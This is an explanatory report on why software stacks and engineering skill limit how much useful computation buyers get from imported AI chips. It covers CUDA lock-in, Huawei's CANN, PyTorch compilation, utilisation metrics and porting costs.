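# Software ecosystems and engineering skill as barriers to using imported AI hardware

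## What turns an AI chip into useful computation

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Huawei makes the Ascend line of neural processing units (NPUs). Manufacturers rate these chips by peak speed, the number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) that the circuits could carry out if they never had to wait. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

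No AI model runs at a chip's peak speed. Its code has to pass through several layers of software, known as the software stack, before it reaches the circuits, and training a large model takes thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. An organisation that obtains advanced chips but lacks a suitable stack, or engineers who can run a large cluster, gets only part of the speed it paid for.

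The size of that loss matters for policy because export controls limit the number and quality of chips a country can get. The United States bars sales to China of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If software and engineering skill limit a buyer more than chip supply does, a count of its chips overstates what it can do with them.

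### From a line of code to the chip

Most developers write models in PyTorch, a framework for the Python programming language. One line of a model might read `y = x @ w`, which multiplies a matrix of data, x, by a matrix of the model's learned numbers (called parameters or weights), w. The line doesn't specify which chip to use, where in memory the numbers sit or in what order to multiply them. The layers underneath have to supply these details.

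PyTorch first breaks the line of code down into basic functions, some for computation and others for communication between chips. According to *Flint* (2026), a paper on planning AI clusters using PyTorch's compiler, the code can then run in two ways. In eager mode, a component called the dispatcher runs the functions one at a time. In compiled mode, PyTorch analyzes many operations together before running any of them.

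*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes three steps in PyTorch's compiled mode. TorchDynamo reads the Python code and extracts a graph of which results feed which operations. TorchInductor then optimises the graph, for instance by fusing several operations into one, and writes low-level code for the target chip. For GPUs that code is in Triton, a language from OpenAI, and the Triton compiler turns it into kernels.

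A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator. (It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) Eager mode needs a ready-made kernel for each function, and chip makers ship these in a kernel library. The kernel's code fixes how to cut the matrices into blocks, which part of the chip handles each block and when to fetch it from memory. Those choices depend on the chip, and a kernel that makes them badly can still give the right answer but takes longer. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Huawei's Ascend 910 as having two dies, each with 24 cores for matrix work and 48 for element-by-element work, so a good kernel for it has to divide the work between two kinds of core.

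Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread x and w over many chips. Each chip multiplies its share, and then the chips have to add up or swap partial results. The communication library carries out these exchanges.

The runtime is the layer below it, which sets up the program, feeds in data, handles the results and writes checkpoints (saved copies of the model from which a run can resume after a fault). *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's TPUs, explains that the runtime either starts compilation on the spot or calls finished kernels from the vendor's library. The last layer is the driver, which the computer's operating system uses to start the chip, allocate memory and schedule commands.

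Nvidia's version of most of this is CUDA, a proprietary platform that dates from 2007. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, which followed in 2019. In *MindVL* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues at Huawei match the two almost layer by layer:

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch, through an adapter called torch_npu |
| Graph optimiser | TensorRT | Graph Engine |
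| Kernel library | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Tools for writing new kernels | CUDA C, CUTLASS | Ascend C |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Nvidia's own | Huawei's own |

The line `y = x @ w` is the same in both columns. Almost everything that decides how fast it runs is different.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

How much the software stack matters depends on the task. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train that model further, on examples and through trial and feedback, until it follows instructions and solves problems well. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests.

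Pre-training places the greatest demands on the stack because thousands of chips must compute and exchange results at every step for weeks, so a weakness in any one layer holds up all the chips. Inference needs only the forward pass through the model, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Zuo and colleagues note that training is usually limited by arithmetic speed, while the token-by-token part of inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

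Chinese firms divide their chips the same way. Large companies run inference for leading models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 on Huawei and Alibaba platforms, while Nvidia remains the usual choice for training frontier models, according to *Nvidia chips*, a digest of South China Morning Post reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP. However, the delivery company Meituan trained its large LongCat-2.0 model entirely on a domestic cluster, and a growing number of Chinese labs are trying out domestic chips for the earlier phases of training, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026).

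### Measuring what a cluster delivers

Engineers measure the speed of a running model by its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own computation. The definition in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, amounts to

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate per chip}}$$

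Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the token uses, two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. Long inputs require additional operations. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 600 billion operations per token, so a chip with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s could process at most 3,750 tokens a second. At an MFU of 40%, it would process 1,500.

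Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which Nvidia's H100 reaches only 70–75% of its peak even when multiplying large matrices. Spreading a model over many chips adds further losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, estimates the communication overhead of one common method at 10–15% on 64 GPUs. When chips work in a chain, each holding some of the model's layers, the later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. The guide estimates this loss at 15–25% for a chain of four stages.

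The guide's rule of thumb is to aim for an MFU above 40% in training, but actual runs can fall well short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia B300 GPUs, after optimisation. Several speakers at a Shanghai industry conference in July 2026 said customers effectively use less than 30% of a server's rated power, according to TMTPost's *AI落地，还差一口气*. These were conference remarks with no stated method, but the figure is in the same range.

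MFU describes a job while it runs. Goodput is the share of a cluster's running time that advances the job, excluding time lost to failures, restarts and repeated work. Wongpanich and colleagues break down Google's losses using three factors that multiply together. Scheduling goodput is the share of time a job has all the chips it needs, since a training job cannot start until every one of them is free. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress, and program goodput is how close the running program comes to its ideal speed. Runtime goodput is nearly the same as goodput as defined above, and program goodput roughly corresponds to MFU.

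Both figures depend on people as well as code. Tacit skill is know-how that manuals and code do not fully convey. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their CUDA-based training code to CANN and keep the systems running. This suggests that documentation alone was not enough, although some of the visits may have been to repair faulty software rather than to share tacit skill.

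Absorption time is the time from the delivery of hardware to a stated milestone. The choice of milestone matters because a first correct run may come long before an efficient run or a full-scale model. Even a correct run can take a long time on an unfamiliar software stack. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of accelerators, describes an attempt to run a LLaMA language model on nine racks of chips from the American company Groq. The attempt took about a year and a half of coordination and compiler trouble, although Groq advertised support for LLaMA. In the end, only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would run.

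These quantities combine into an estimate of what a cluster achieves over a whole project:

$$\text{useful computation} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{goodput} \times (\text{project length} - \text{absorption time})$$

In this example with invented figures, two organisations each own 10,000 identical chips. One reaches 40% MFU and 90% goodput, so it gets 36% of peak performance. The other reaches 12% and 70%, so it gets 8.4%. The stronger organisation does about 4.3 times as much work per month of running, and the weaker one would need about 43,000 chips to match it. If the project lasts twelve months and absorption takes the stronger organisation two months and the weaker one six, the stronger organisation does about seven times as much work in total.

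The arithmetic simplifies a real project by treating the absorption period as a total loss followed by full speed, whereas real teams improve gradually. The factors also affect one another. MFU tends to fall as a job spreads over more chips, so 43,000 is probably too few. It is also easy to count a loss twice. Beam's MFU drops from 21% to 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts, so a calculation that starts from 18% would double-count that warm-up if it deducted it again under goodput.

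The formula also limits how much better software can help. An organisation that already gets 36% of peak performance could gain at most a factor of 2.8 from a perfect software stack and perfect operations, while the number of chips has no such limit.

### Familiar stacks and new stacks

The claim under examination is that software and skill, rather than chips, are the real barrier to using advanced AI hardware. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post article, makes a version of this claim, saying the biggest obstacle "may no longer be the chips themselves" but everything developers have built around them. One researcher in that article estimated that moving an established operation to Chinese hardware would add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. A project that takes 50% longer does two-thirds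 as much work per month. That loss is far smaller than the invented factor of 4.3, but the 50% is one person's estimate of a minimum.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, takes the opposite view. He put China six to 18 months behind the United States and blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). But DeepSeek is one of China's strongest labs, and a buyer without engineers like DeepSeek's might find talent scarcer than Liang does. Blablová and Rahman count both chip manufacturing and software as bottlenecks.

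Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of purchase as one. In one kind, the buyer gets chips that run the stack its engineers already know. A Chinese lab that adds Nvidia GPUs keeps its code, tools and staff experience, whether the chips sit in its own building or in a rented data centre in Southeast Asia. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the news agency AFP that Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's best chips, and China Money Network lists smuggling and overseas rental as the likely routes. Domestic chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still leads in frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). On a familiar stack, the main barrier is the skill needed to run a very large job. This barrier is substantial, as Beam's 21% shows that CUDA alone does not guarantee a high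 MFU.

If the buyer instead gets chips that need a new software stack, its engineers must also port their software, which means making code written for one accelerator run correctly and fast on another. According to *The xPU-athalon*, PyTorch has more than 3,000 operators, the basic operations from which developers build models, while the software for SambaNova's accelerators supports a number in the low hundreds. Where an operator is missing, the engineers have to write a kernel for it or change the model.

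How hard it is to port software depends partly on what counts as success, as two Huawei papers from 2025 show. Zuo and colleagues wrote in June that CANN's adapters make porting existing workloads "almost friction-free". Three months later, Chen and colleagues wrote that widely used training software for Nvidia GPUs cannot run directly on Ascend, and that simple adaptation is costly and loses performance. Zuo's team was describing a system for inference and Chen's a system for training, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the gap between getting code to run and getting it to run fast. An adapter such as torch_npu is meant to make Ascend a drop-in replacement beneath PyTorch, which works with CUDA by default, as ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains. The adapter can redirect each function to a Huawei kernel, but the code will still run slowly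 if that kernel is poor.

Most of the evidence on changing software stacks comes from Ascend, which is a domestic product in China. A Chinese lab's move to Ascend therefore shows what changing stacks involves, but not what importing chips involves. Chinese labs on Nvidia GPUs are in the opposite position, using imported or rented chips with a familiar stack. A buyer in a third country that ordered Ascend chips would have to import the hardware and adopt a new stack, perhaps with less help, since Huawei's engineers can reach Baidu or Tencent more easily than a customer abroad. The Chinese record may therefore understate how hard the move would be elsewhere.

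## How CUDA ties code, tools and people to Nvidia

Most AI software is designed for Nvidia chips because it relies on CUDA, which Nvidia builds only for its own GPUs. An organisation that wants to use another maker's chips faces a switching cost, which is the money, time and performance it loses by moving to another software stack. Economists call it lock-in when this cost keeps users with a supplier even though a rival sells something cheaper or better.

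### How CUDA became the default

In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted to run scientific calculations on a graphics card had to write them as if they were drawing instructions. Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, which let programmers write code in the syntax of C and C++, two very common languages, and run it directly on the GPU. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was betting that GPUs could do general computing when almost all scientific work ran on ordinary processors.

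According to ChinaTalk, the bet ran into a circular problem. Developers needed hardware to test their software on, customers needed software to run on their hardware, and neither group would commit first. Nvidia got round this by using its gaming cards, which many people already owned. It gave the CUDA toolkit away, though it kept the source code closed. It also started a developer conference and had its engineers help scientists port their algorithms.

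Deep learning became CUDA's decisive use in 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming cards. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and other groups copied its method and its use of Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia then added cuDNN, its kernel library for neural networks. By the time Meta released PyTorch in 2017, CUDA had been on the market for ten years, and Nvidia GPUs were the natural choice of hardware for the framework.

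### What a user would have to leave behind

The most visible tie is code written in CUDA. A CUDA kernel describes what one thread does, and the GPU runs many thousands of threads at once in groups of 32. Programmers often write the group size into their code, along with assumptions about how much fast memory threads share. These details don't transfer to a chip with a different layout. Most machine-learning developers write Python and don't use CUDA directly, but they rely on packages written with it, and somebody has to rewrite those packages before the Python code can run on non-Nvidia chips.

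Nvidia's libraries also tie users to its chips. When PyTorch calls cuDNN, it gets a kernel that Nvidia's engineers tuned for the generation of GPU in use. These kernels are mostly closed source, so users can't recompile them for another chip. Nvidia does publish the source code of NCCL, its communication library, but designs it around its own chips and the links between them. Other chip makers have counterparts to both. According to ChinaTalk, these are usually less mature, and some Nvidia libraries have no replacement.

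Open-source projects strengthen the tie to Nvidia because their volunteers and sponsors mostly own Nvidia hardware. PyTorch's developers test and tune new operators on CUDA first, and the standard installation command sets PyTorch up for Nvidia GPUs. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that developers of inference engines, the programs that serve a finished model to users, also tuned them around CUDA for years and left Huawei to adapt its own chips at high cost and with slow returns.

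The release of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in 2026 showed how much this order matters to users. The two main open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, ran the model on Nvidia GPUs from release, and most of the published settings worked without major trouble, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. On AMD's GPUs, neither engine could yet run the model across several machines. *The Co-Design*, an article in the newsletter China AI Dispatch, puts AMD's speed at launch at one or two tokens per second, too slow to use. Nvidia's own serving engine, however, had a bug that silently corrupted the model's internal values, and SemiAnalysis submitted the fix nine days later.

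Debuggers and profilers also tie engineers to a platform. A profiler such as Nvidia's Nsight records when each kernel starts and stops, how long data takes to move and when the GPU sits idle. It can also show whether a slow kernel is waiting for memory or for arithmetic. Other makers ship profilers too, but an engineer has to learn what a normal trace looks like on the new chip before they can recognise an abnormal one. Reliability also makes debugging easier. ChinaTalk recounts that SemiAnalysis met no Nvidia-specific bugs when it benchmarked the H100 and H200 GPUs for training, so an engineer who gets a wrong answer on those chips can reasonably start by checking their own code, whereas on a less reliable stack the error could come from any layer.

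CUDA also ties people to Nvidia through what they know. Universities teach GPU programming with CUDA, and someone who gets an obscure error message can usually find someone else who has had it. ChinaTalk compared Nvidia's and Huawei's developer forums in 2025. Nvidia's CUDA page had several threads only days old, while the newest posts on Huawei's CANN pages dated from January. An intern who spent six months working with Huawei's Ascend 910B chips wrote that solutions were hard to find online and that some problems needed Huawei's maintenance engineers.

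### Why one user's choice affects the others

These ties reinforce one another. Each new CUDA user may report a bug, answer a forum question or publish a kernel that helps other users. Library authors test on the chips most of their users have, which makes those chips a safer purchase for the next buyer. Students learn CUDA because employers use it, and employers keep using it partly because new recruits know it. Economists call this a network effect. As a result, the first buyers to switch to a rival chip can lose out even if everyone would be better off switching together.

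DeepSeek's V4 illustrates how moving first can delay a model. The company reportedly held it back by almost three months so that its engineers could rework inference for Huawei's stack, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article on the launch. Most other Chinese labs can't spend that long, the article argues, because they have to launch products and raise money. DeepSeek had an unusual reason to accept the delay. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei needed a leading lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek needed more computing power than it could buy.

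Once one lab has done a port, others can follow with less work. Suppose a port takes ten engineers six months, or 60 engineer-months. If ten labs each do the work separately, they spend 600 engineer-months in total. If one lab publishes a port that the others can adapt with six engineer-months each, the total falls to 114. DeepSeek has done something like this by publishing Ascend versions of its programming tools (Uko 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*).

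A platform's network effect also depends on who owns the platform. Many of China's largest technology companies compete with Huawei and hesitate to commit to its platform, according to the hardware site Wccftech. They also hold large stocks of Nvidia GPUs, so they can delay switching.

### Ways round CUDA

Translating source code is the oldest way to move CUDA programs off Nvidia hardware. AMD designed its programming interface, HIP, to look almost the same as CUDA. AMD's conversion tools replace the Nvidia function names in a CUDA program with their HIP equivalents, and its compiler then builds the program for AMD GPUs. This works for most ordinary code, but the tools can't translate closed libraries. A program that calls cuDNN has to call AMD's counterpart instead, and any weakness in that counterpart affects the program. The tools also don't retune code for AMD's hardware. AMD's data-centre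 GPUs run threads in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes groups of 32 may run slowly or give wrong results until a programmer fixes it by hand.

ZLUDA, a project by the developer Andrzej Janik, works without the source code. It takes a program already built with Nvidia's compiler and translates it for another GPU as the program runs. In principle the user changes nothing, which makes ZLUDA attractive for software whose source is unavailable. But it has to imitate Nvidia's driver and provide substitutes for its libraries, and Nvidia keeps changing both. The project has also had trouble finding a stable sponsor. Janik first built it for Intel GPUs, then for AMD's with AMD's funding. AMD ended the funding, and in 2024 it had Janik take down the code he had written under the contract. He restarted from an older version.

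Nvidia's licence adds a legal risk. As of 2024, the CUDA toolkit licence forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. The clause seems aimed at ZLUDA's method, since ZLUDA works on that output. It does not clearly cover HIP, which converts source code that the developer wrote. How far Nvidia could enforce the clause is uncertain. European Union law, for example, lets users decompile software under certain conditions to make other programs work with it, even where a licence forbids this. Still, a large company may avoid a tool that exposes it to a dispute with its main chip supplier.

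Some Chinese chip makers build CUDA compatibility into their products. Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU company, has a CUDA-like platform called MUSA and a tool that converts CUDA source code for it. The company said in 2024 that neither fell under Nvidia's clause. Huawei's newer Ascend chips support SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"), the programming style CUDA uses. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investor newsletter Convequity, describes this as a step towards CUDA compatibility. SIMT should make it easier to rewrite a CUDA kernel for Ascend, because the programmer can divide the work in the same way. It doesn't make CUDA programs run on Ascend unchanged, and the underlying memory layout is still different.

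Framework plug-ins avoid CUDA code by working one layer higher. Because Huawei's torch_npu is outside PyTorch's main code, PyTorch's automatic tests don't check each change against it. According to ChinaTalk, a Huawei engineer said in 2024 that devices in this position often have stability problems. A new PyTorch version can break the plug-in, and the plug-in doesn't help with third-party extensions that have their own CUDA kernels.

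A lab can also export a trained model from PyTorch to ONNX, a standard file format that other software can load. This lets the lab train on Nvidia GPUs and run the model on Ascend. However, some PyTorch operations do not export cleanly, and the new chip still needs a good kernel for every operation in the file. ONNX also does little to help a lab move training to another chip.

### What a 50% penalty means for price and supply

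ChinaTechNews repeats the 50% estimate from the *South China Morning Post*'s article of 10 August 2026, *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*. The figure is one researcher's minimum for moving an established operation to Ascend, and it has no published method.

According to the same article, the engineering work alone might take a few developers several extra weeks for an open model, and about ten engineers more than half a year for a difficult migration. UDLAP, which also summarises the article, gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the difficult case and calls it closed, although Moonshot had released the model's weights two weeks earlier. The newspaper's source may have had in mind the complete training code, which open weights do not include.

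The two sets of figures measure different things. Ten engineers working for half a year is five engineer-years, or $1.5 million at an assumed $300,000 per engineer per year. That is half the cost of a $3 million project but only 1.5% of a $100 million one. For a large project, most of the extra 50% would have to come from slower code and from chips standing idle while engineers fix problems.

How much cheaper would the other chip have to be to make up for this? Let p be the extra cost as a fraction (0.5 here), and s the share of the project's budget that goes on chips. If the other chip has the same speed, the discount d that brings the total back to where it started is

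$$d = \frac{p}{(1+p)\,s}$$

The extra cost may also shrink with experience. If a first project costs 50% more and the next four each cost 10% more (invented figures), the average extra cost over five equal projects is 18%.

| Share of budget spent on chips | Discount needed, 50% extra cost | Discount needed, 18% extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 15% |
| 70% | 48% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 31% |

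If chips make up less than a third of the budget, even free chips would not offset a 50% penalty. A slower chip needs a larger discount, unless the researcher's 50% figure already accounts for the difference in speed. The thresholds are much lower for an organisation that plans to stay on the new stack, which helps explain why it might switch when a start-up with one model to train would not.

By the same figure, a twelve-month project would take 50% longer and finish after 18 months, so the move saves time only if Nvidia chips would arrive more than six months later than the alternative. A buyer could also use 50% more chips to make up the delay, but only the part of it that is computing time, because extra chips don't speed up debugging.

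Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also scarce. Domestic supply should reach about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand of more than five million, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been buying Nvidia workstation chips, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, that suit simpler workloads. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of an upcoming model, the RTX Pro 5500. The shortage and CUDA each explain part of this demand, and one argument for selling China more Nvidia chips is based on Chinese companies' attachment to CUDA.

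### Where the lock-in is weak

Code written entirely in PyTorch is the easiest to move to another chip. The visible changes can be as small as replacing "cuda" with "npu" where the code selects a device. Chip makers have a strong incentive to make this work well. SemiAnalysis noted in October 2026 that Amazon had added native PyTorch support to Trainium, its own AI chip. Moving code this way fails when a model needs an operation that the chip maker hasn't covered, or when a lab has written CUDA kernels for speed.

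Developers also depend less on CUDA for inference. Serving a model needs no backward pass, and most large language models share a few basic designs, so a chip maker can cover much of the market by tuning a limited set of kernels. A few inference engines handle much of the serving, so porting one to a new chip can reach many users. Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM that lets other chips connect to it, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own engine, DeepInfer, supports both companies' chips.

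Huawei's initial support for Kimi K3 was more complete for inference than for training. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July 2026, and Alibaba Cloud and Huawei supported it the same day, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Huawei's announcement, as reported in IT之家's *华为官宣昇腾0day支持Kimi K3的训练适配及推理部署* (2026), covered inference through vLLM and SGLang. For training, Huawei had adapted only the basic functions, on a version of the model with fewer layers. That was enough to check that the code ran, but far from training the full model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

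In December 2026 analysts at the American brokerage Bernstein argued that CUDA's advantage in inference is disappearing. In their note, as reported by the Chinese technology news site 快科技 in *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model earns 118 yuan per chip per hour on Huawei's Ascend 950 and 318 yuan on Nvidia's GB200. The GB200 earns 2.7 times as much, but in China it sells for three times its American price. Bernstein estimates that at 60% utilisation an Ascend cluster pays for itself in 11.4 months and a GB200 cluster in 18.

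DeepSeek published the 118 yuan figure on 1 December along with its production code for Ascend. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, the company measured it on live traffic at off-peak prices, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) directly compares the Ascend 950DT with a competing chip. With few users, the Ascend chip generated text for each of them at 94% of the competitor's speed, but its total throughput was 33% of the competitor's for reading input and 42% for generating output. The revenue ratio of 37% falls between those two throughput figures.

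DeepSeek's data are good evidence that a leading lab can run a large commercial service without CUDA. They don't show how much of the performance gap is due to the chip and how much to its software, because a throughput of 33% could come from slower hardware, less mature kernels or both. Bernstein's payback comparison depends heavily on what Nvidia's chips cost in China. If the cost of a GB200 cluster fell by 37% and nothing else changed, the two clusters would pay back equally fast. At a third of the present cost, the GB200 cluster would pay back in six months. 快科技 likewise argues that Nvidia would still have the cost advantage without the inflated prices.

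On these numbers, a buyer outside China who can get Nvidia chips at ordinary prices would have little financial reason to switch to Ascend, even for inference. Buyers inside China do have a financial reason to choose Ascend, and because DeepSeek published its code, the next company to serve V4.1 Flash on an Ascend 950 can start from a working system.

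## What compilers do for a model, and what fails when coverage is thin

DeepSeek's published code helps a company that serves the same model on the same chip. A company with a different model depends on how much of that model the new chip's compiler and kernel library already cover. Where coverage is missing, the model may slow down, crash, or keep running and give wrong answers. Wrong answers do the most damage because a model can produce them for days before anyone finds the cause.

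### From single operations to a compiled graph

The line `y = relu(x @ w + b)` extends the earlier example by adding b to the product and replacing negative results with zero. In eager mode, the host (the ordinary processor that controls the accelerator) launches a separate kernel for each of the three operations.

Eager mode wastes time on kernel launches and memory traffic. If the host needs 10 microseconds to launch a kernel that runs for 6, the chip sits idle 40% of the time. If the product x @ w contains N numbers, the multiplication kernel writes N numbers to memory, and the addition kernel and the last kernel each read and write N, for a total of 5N. Fusing the three steps into one kernel would keep the intermediate results on the chip and write only the final N.

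A compiler needs the whole sequence of operations in advance to fuse them. TorchDynamo simulates the execution of Python's bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python makes from a program, and records the operations as a graph. For training, a component called AOTAutograd builds the backward pass ahead of time, according to *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026). When some Python code doesn't fit in a graph, TorchDynamo captures partial graphs around it and leaves that code to the ordinary Python interpreter, as *TorchProbe* (2023) describes. The program still gives the right answer, but the compiler can't fuse operations across the gap.

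A captured graph is valid only under the conditions in which TorchDynamo recorded it. If the code takes one branch for inputs longer than 10 tokens and another for the rest, the graph contains only the branch that ran. PyTorch therefore attaches a guard, a check such as "length > 10". On later calls it reuses the graph if the guard holds and compiles again if it doesn't. The inference engine vLLM drops these guards on the assumption that this is safe, and users have to debug the cases where it isn't.

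TorchInductor then rewrites the graph as loops over individual numbers. Adding b and removing negatives both loop over the same N positions, so it can merge them into one loop. *Optimus* (2026) describes how it forms such fusion groups and generates code for each. Because TorchInductor writes the merged kernel while the program runs, it can fuse a combination that no library author foresaw.

Inference engines often save launch time without creating new kernels by running the model once, recording the sequence of kernel launches, and then replaying the whole sequence with one command. Nvidia's version is CUDA Graphs. The recording fixes one path through the program, so a replay can't switch to another branch, according to the documentation of xLLM, an inference engine. Shapes must also match, so engines record graphs for a few sizes, or buckets, and pad each batch up to the next one. With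 buckets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a batch of five requests runs as eight, and three-eighths of the work is padding. vLLM splits the recording around operations that don't work with CUDA Graphs and runs those parts separately.

When the compiler doesn't cover an operation or a shape, the program should fall back to a method that is slower but still correct, such as eager mode. Without a proper fallback, a compiled model can give wrong outputs with no crash or warning. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* examines 116 confirmed bugs that caused such errors. In four, the compiler left out a call it didn't support. Another five came from reusing a stored graph after conditions had changed. One test model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over six calls but returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5.

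These bugs are not rare on the most widely used stack. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports in the year to April 2025, 138 concerned the compiler, and 57 of those were about wrong outputs. One such bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging in training. A heavily used compiler attracts more reports, so these numbers don't show that PyTorch's compiler is worse than others. But a new stack's faults should be compared with a baseline well above zero.

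### TorchInductor, XLA and ACL Graph

Google's compiler, XLA, works on larger units of code than TorchInductor does. Developers usually write the model in JAX, a Google framework, and the TPU version of XLA compiles the whole program into TPU machine instructions. This lets it plan computation, memory and communication together, but it needs to know the tensor shapes in advance. Amazon uses XLA for one step in compiling models for its own AI chips, and its pipeline produces a separate program for each bucket, or preset input size, according to AWS's *Compilation*. An input of any other size must be padded to fit a bucket, or the model must be compiled again.

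Outside users also can't repair the TPU version of XLA themselves because its source code is closed, whereas TorchInductor's is public. In its review of Google's seventh-generation TPU, SemiAnalysis named the closed source code of the compiler and runtime as the main thing holding the TPU back as a rival to CUDA.

On Ascend, vLLM uses ACL Graph, which records and replays kernel launches much as CUDA Graphs does. Yu (2026) points out in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* that this inference path has no just-in-time compiler like TorchInductor to write new kernels. The kernels come from Huawei's library, or the stack compiles them ahead of time. CANN includes a graph engine that fuses operations and plans memory, as Zuo and colleagues describe, so the limitation applies to this inference path and not to all of Huawei's software.

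vLLM has since narrowed the gap. From version 0.15 its Ascend plug-in can replace known sequences with ready-made fused kernels, for example an addition followed by a common normalisation step, according to vLLM's *Graph Mode Guide*. This helps where Huawei's engineers have already written the fused kernel. A sequence that isn't on the list still runs as separate kernels. Users can also have the engine build kernels for fixed shapes at start-up, which may take tens of minutes.

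| | TorchInductor | XLA on TPUs | ACL Graph in vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Parts of a Python program | The whole program | A sequence of kernel launches |
| Where fused kernels come from | The compiler writes them | The compiler writes them | Mostly a library of known patterns |
| A new input shape | Recompiles if a guard fails | Pads or recompiles | Pads or runs in eager mode |
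| An uncovered operation | Runs in Python or as a library kernel | Needs a rewrite or a custom kernel | Runs in eager mode, if a kernel exists |

Coverage also varies within ACL Graph. The plug-in's standard code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, supports graph execution for any mix of requests. Its code for the newer attention designs in DeepSeek's models supports it only for uniform batches. Huawei Cloud's *Graph Mode* describes ACL Graph as experimental and recommends a Huawei alternative. According to Huawei Cloud's *Introduction to Ascend-vLLM*, that alternative also returns to eager mode when something is unsupported.

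Hand-tuned kernels can make a particular model run fast even when compiler coverage is thin. Zuo and colleagues tuned kernels by hand for DeepSeek-R1 and processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second on each Ascend 910. That was faster, relative to peak arithmetic speed, than published results on Nvidia's H100. But it took a large team from Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow, working on one model. A compiler that generates kernels gives part of that benefit to users without a large team.

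### Why combinations are harder than single features

A chip maker can test each feature of an inference engine and still ship an engine that fails when a customer turns on several at once. There are many such features. Five of them are ways to spread a model over chips:

- Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the layers.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model.
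- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and it places those sub-networks on different chips.
- Sequence parallelism splits the input by position.

An engine may also offer quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits), image input, graph capture and speculative decoding, in which a small component guesses the next tokens and the main model checks them. That makes nine features that can each be on or off, giving 2⁹ = 512 configurations. Testing the plain engine and then each feature by itself takes ten runs, which cover about 2% of the configurations. A tenth feature adds one run but doubles the configurations to 1,024.

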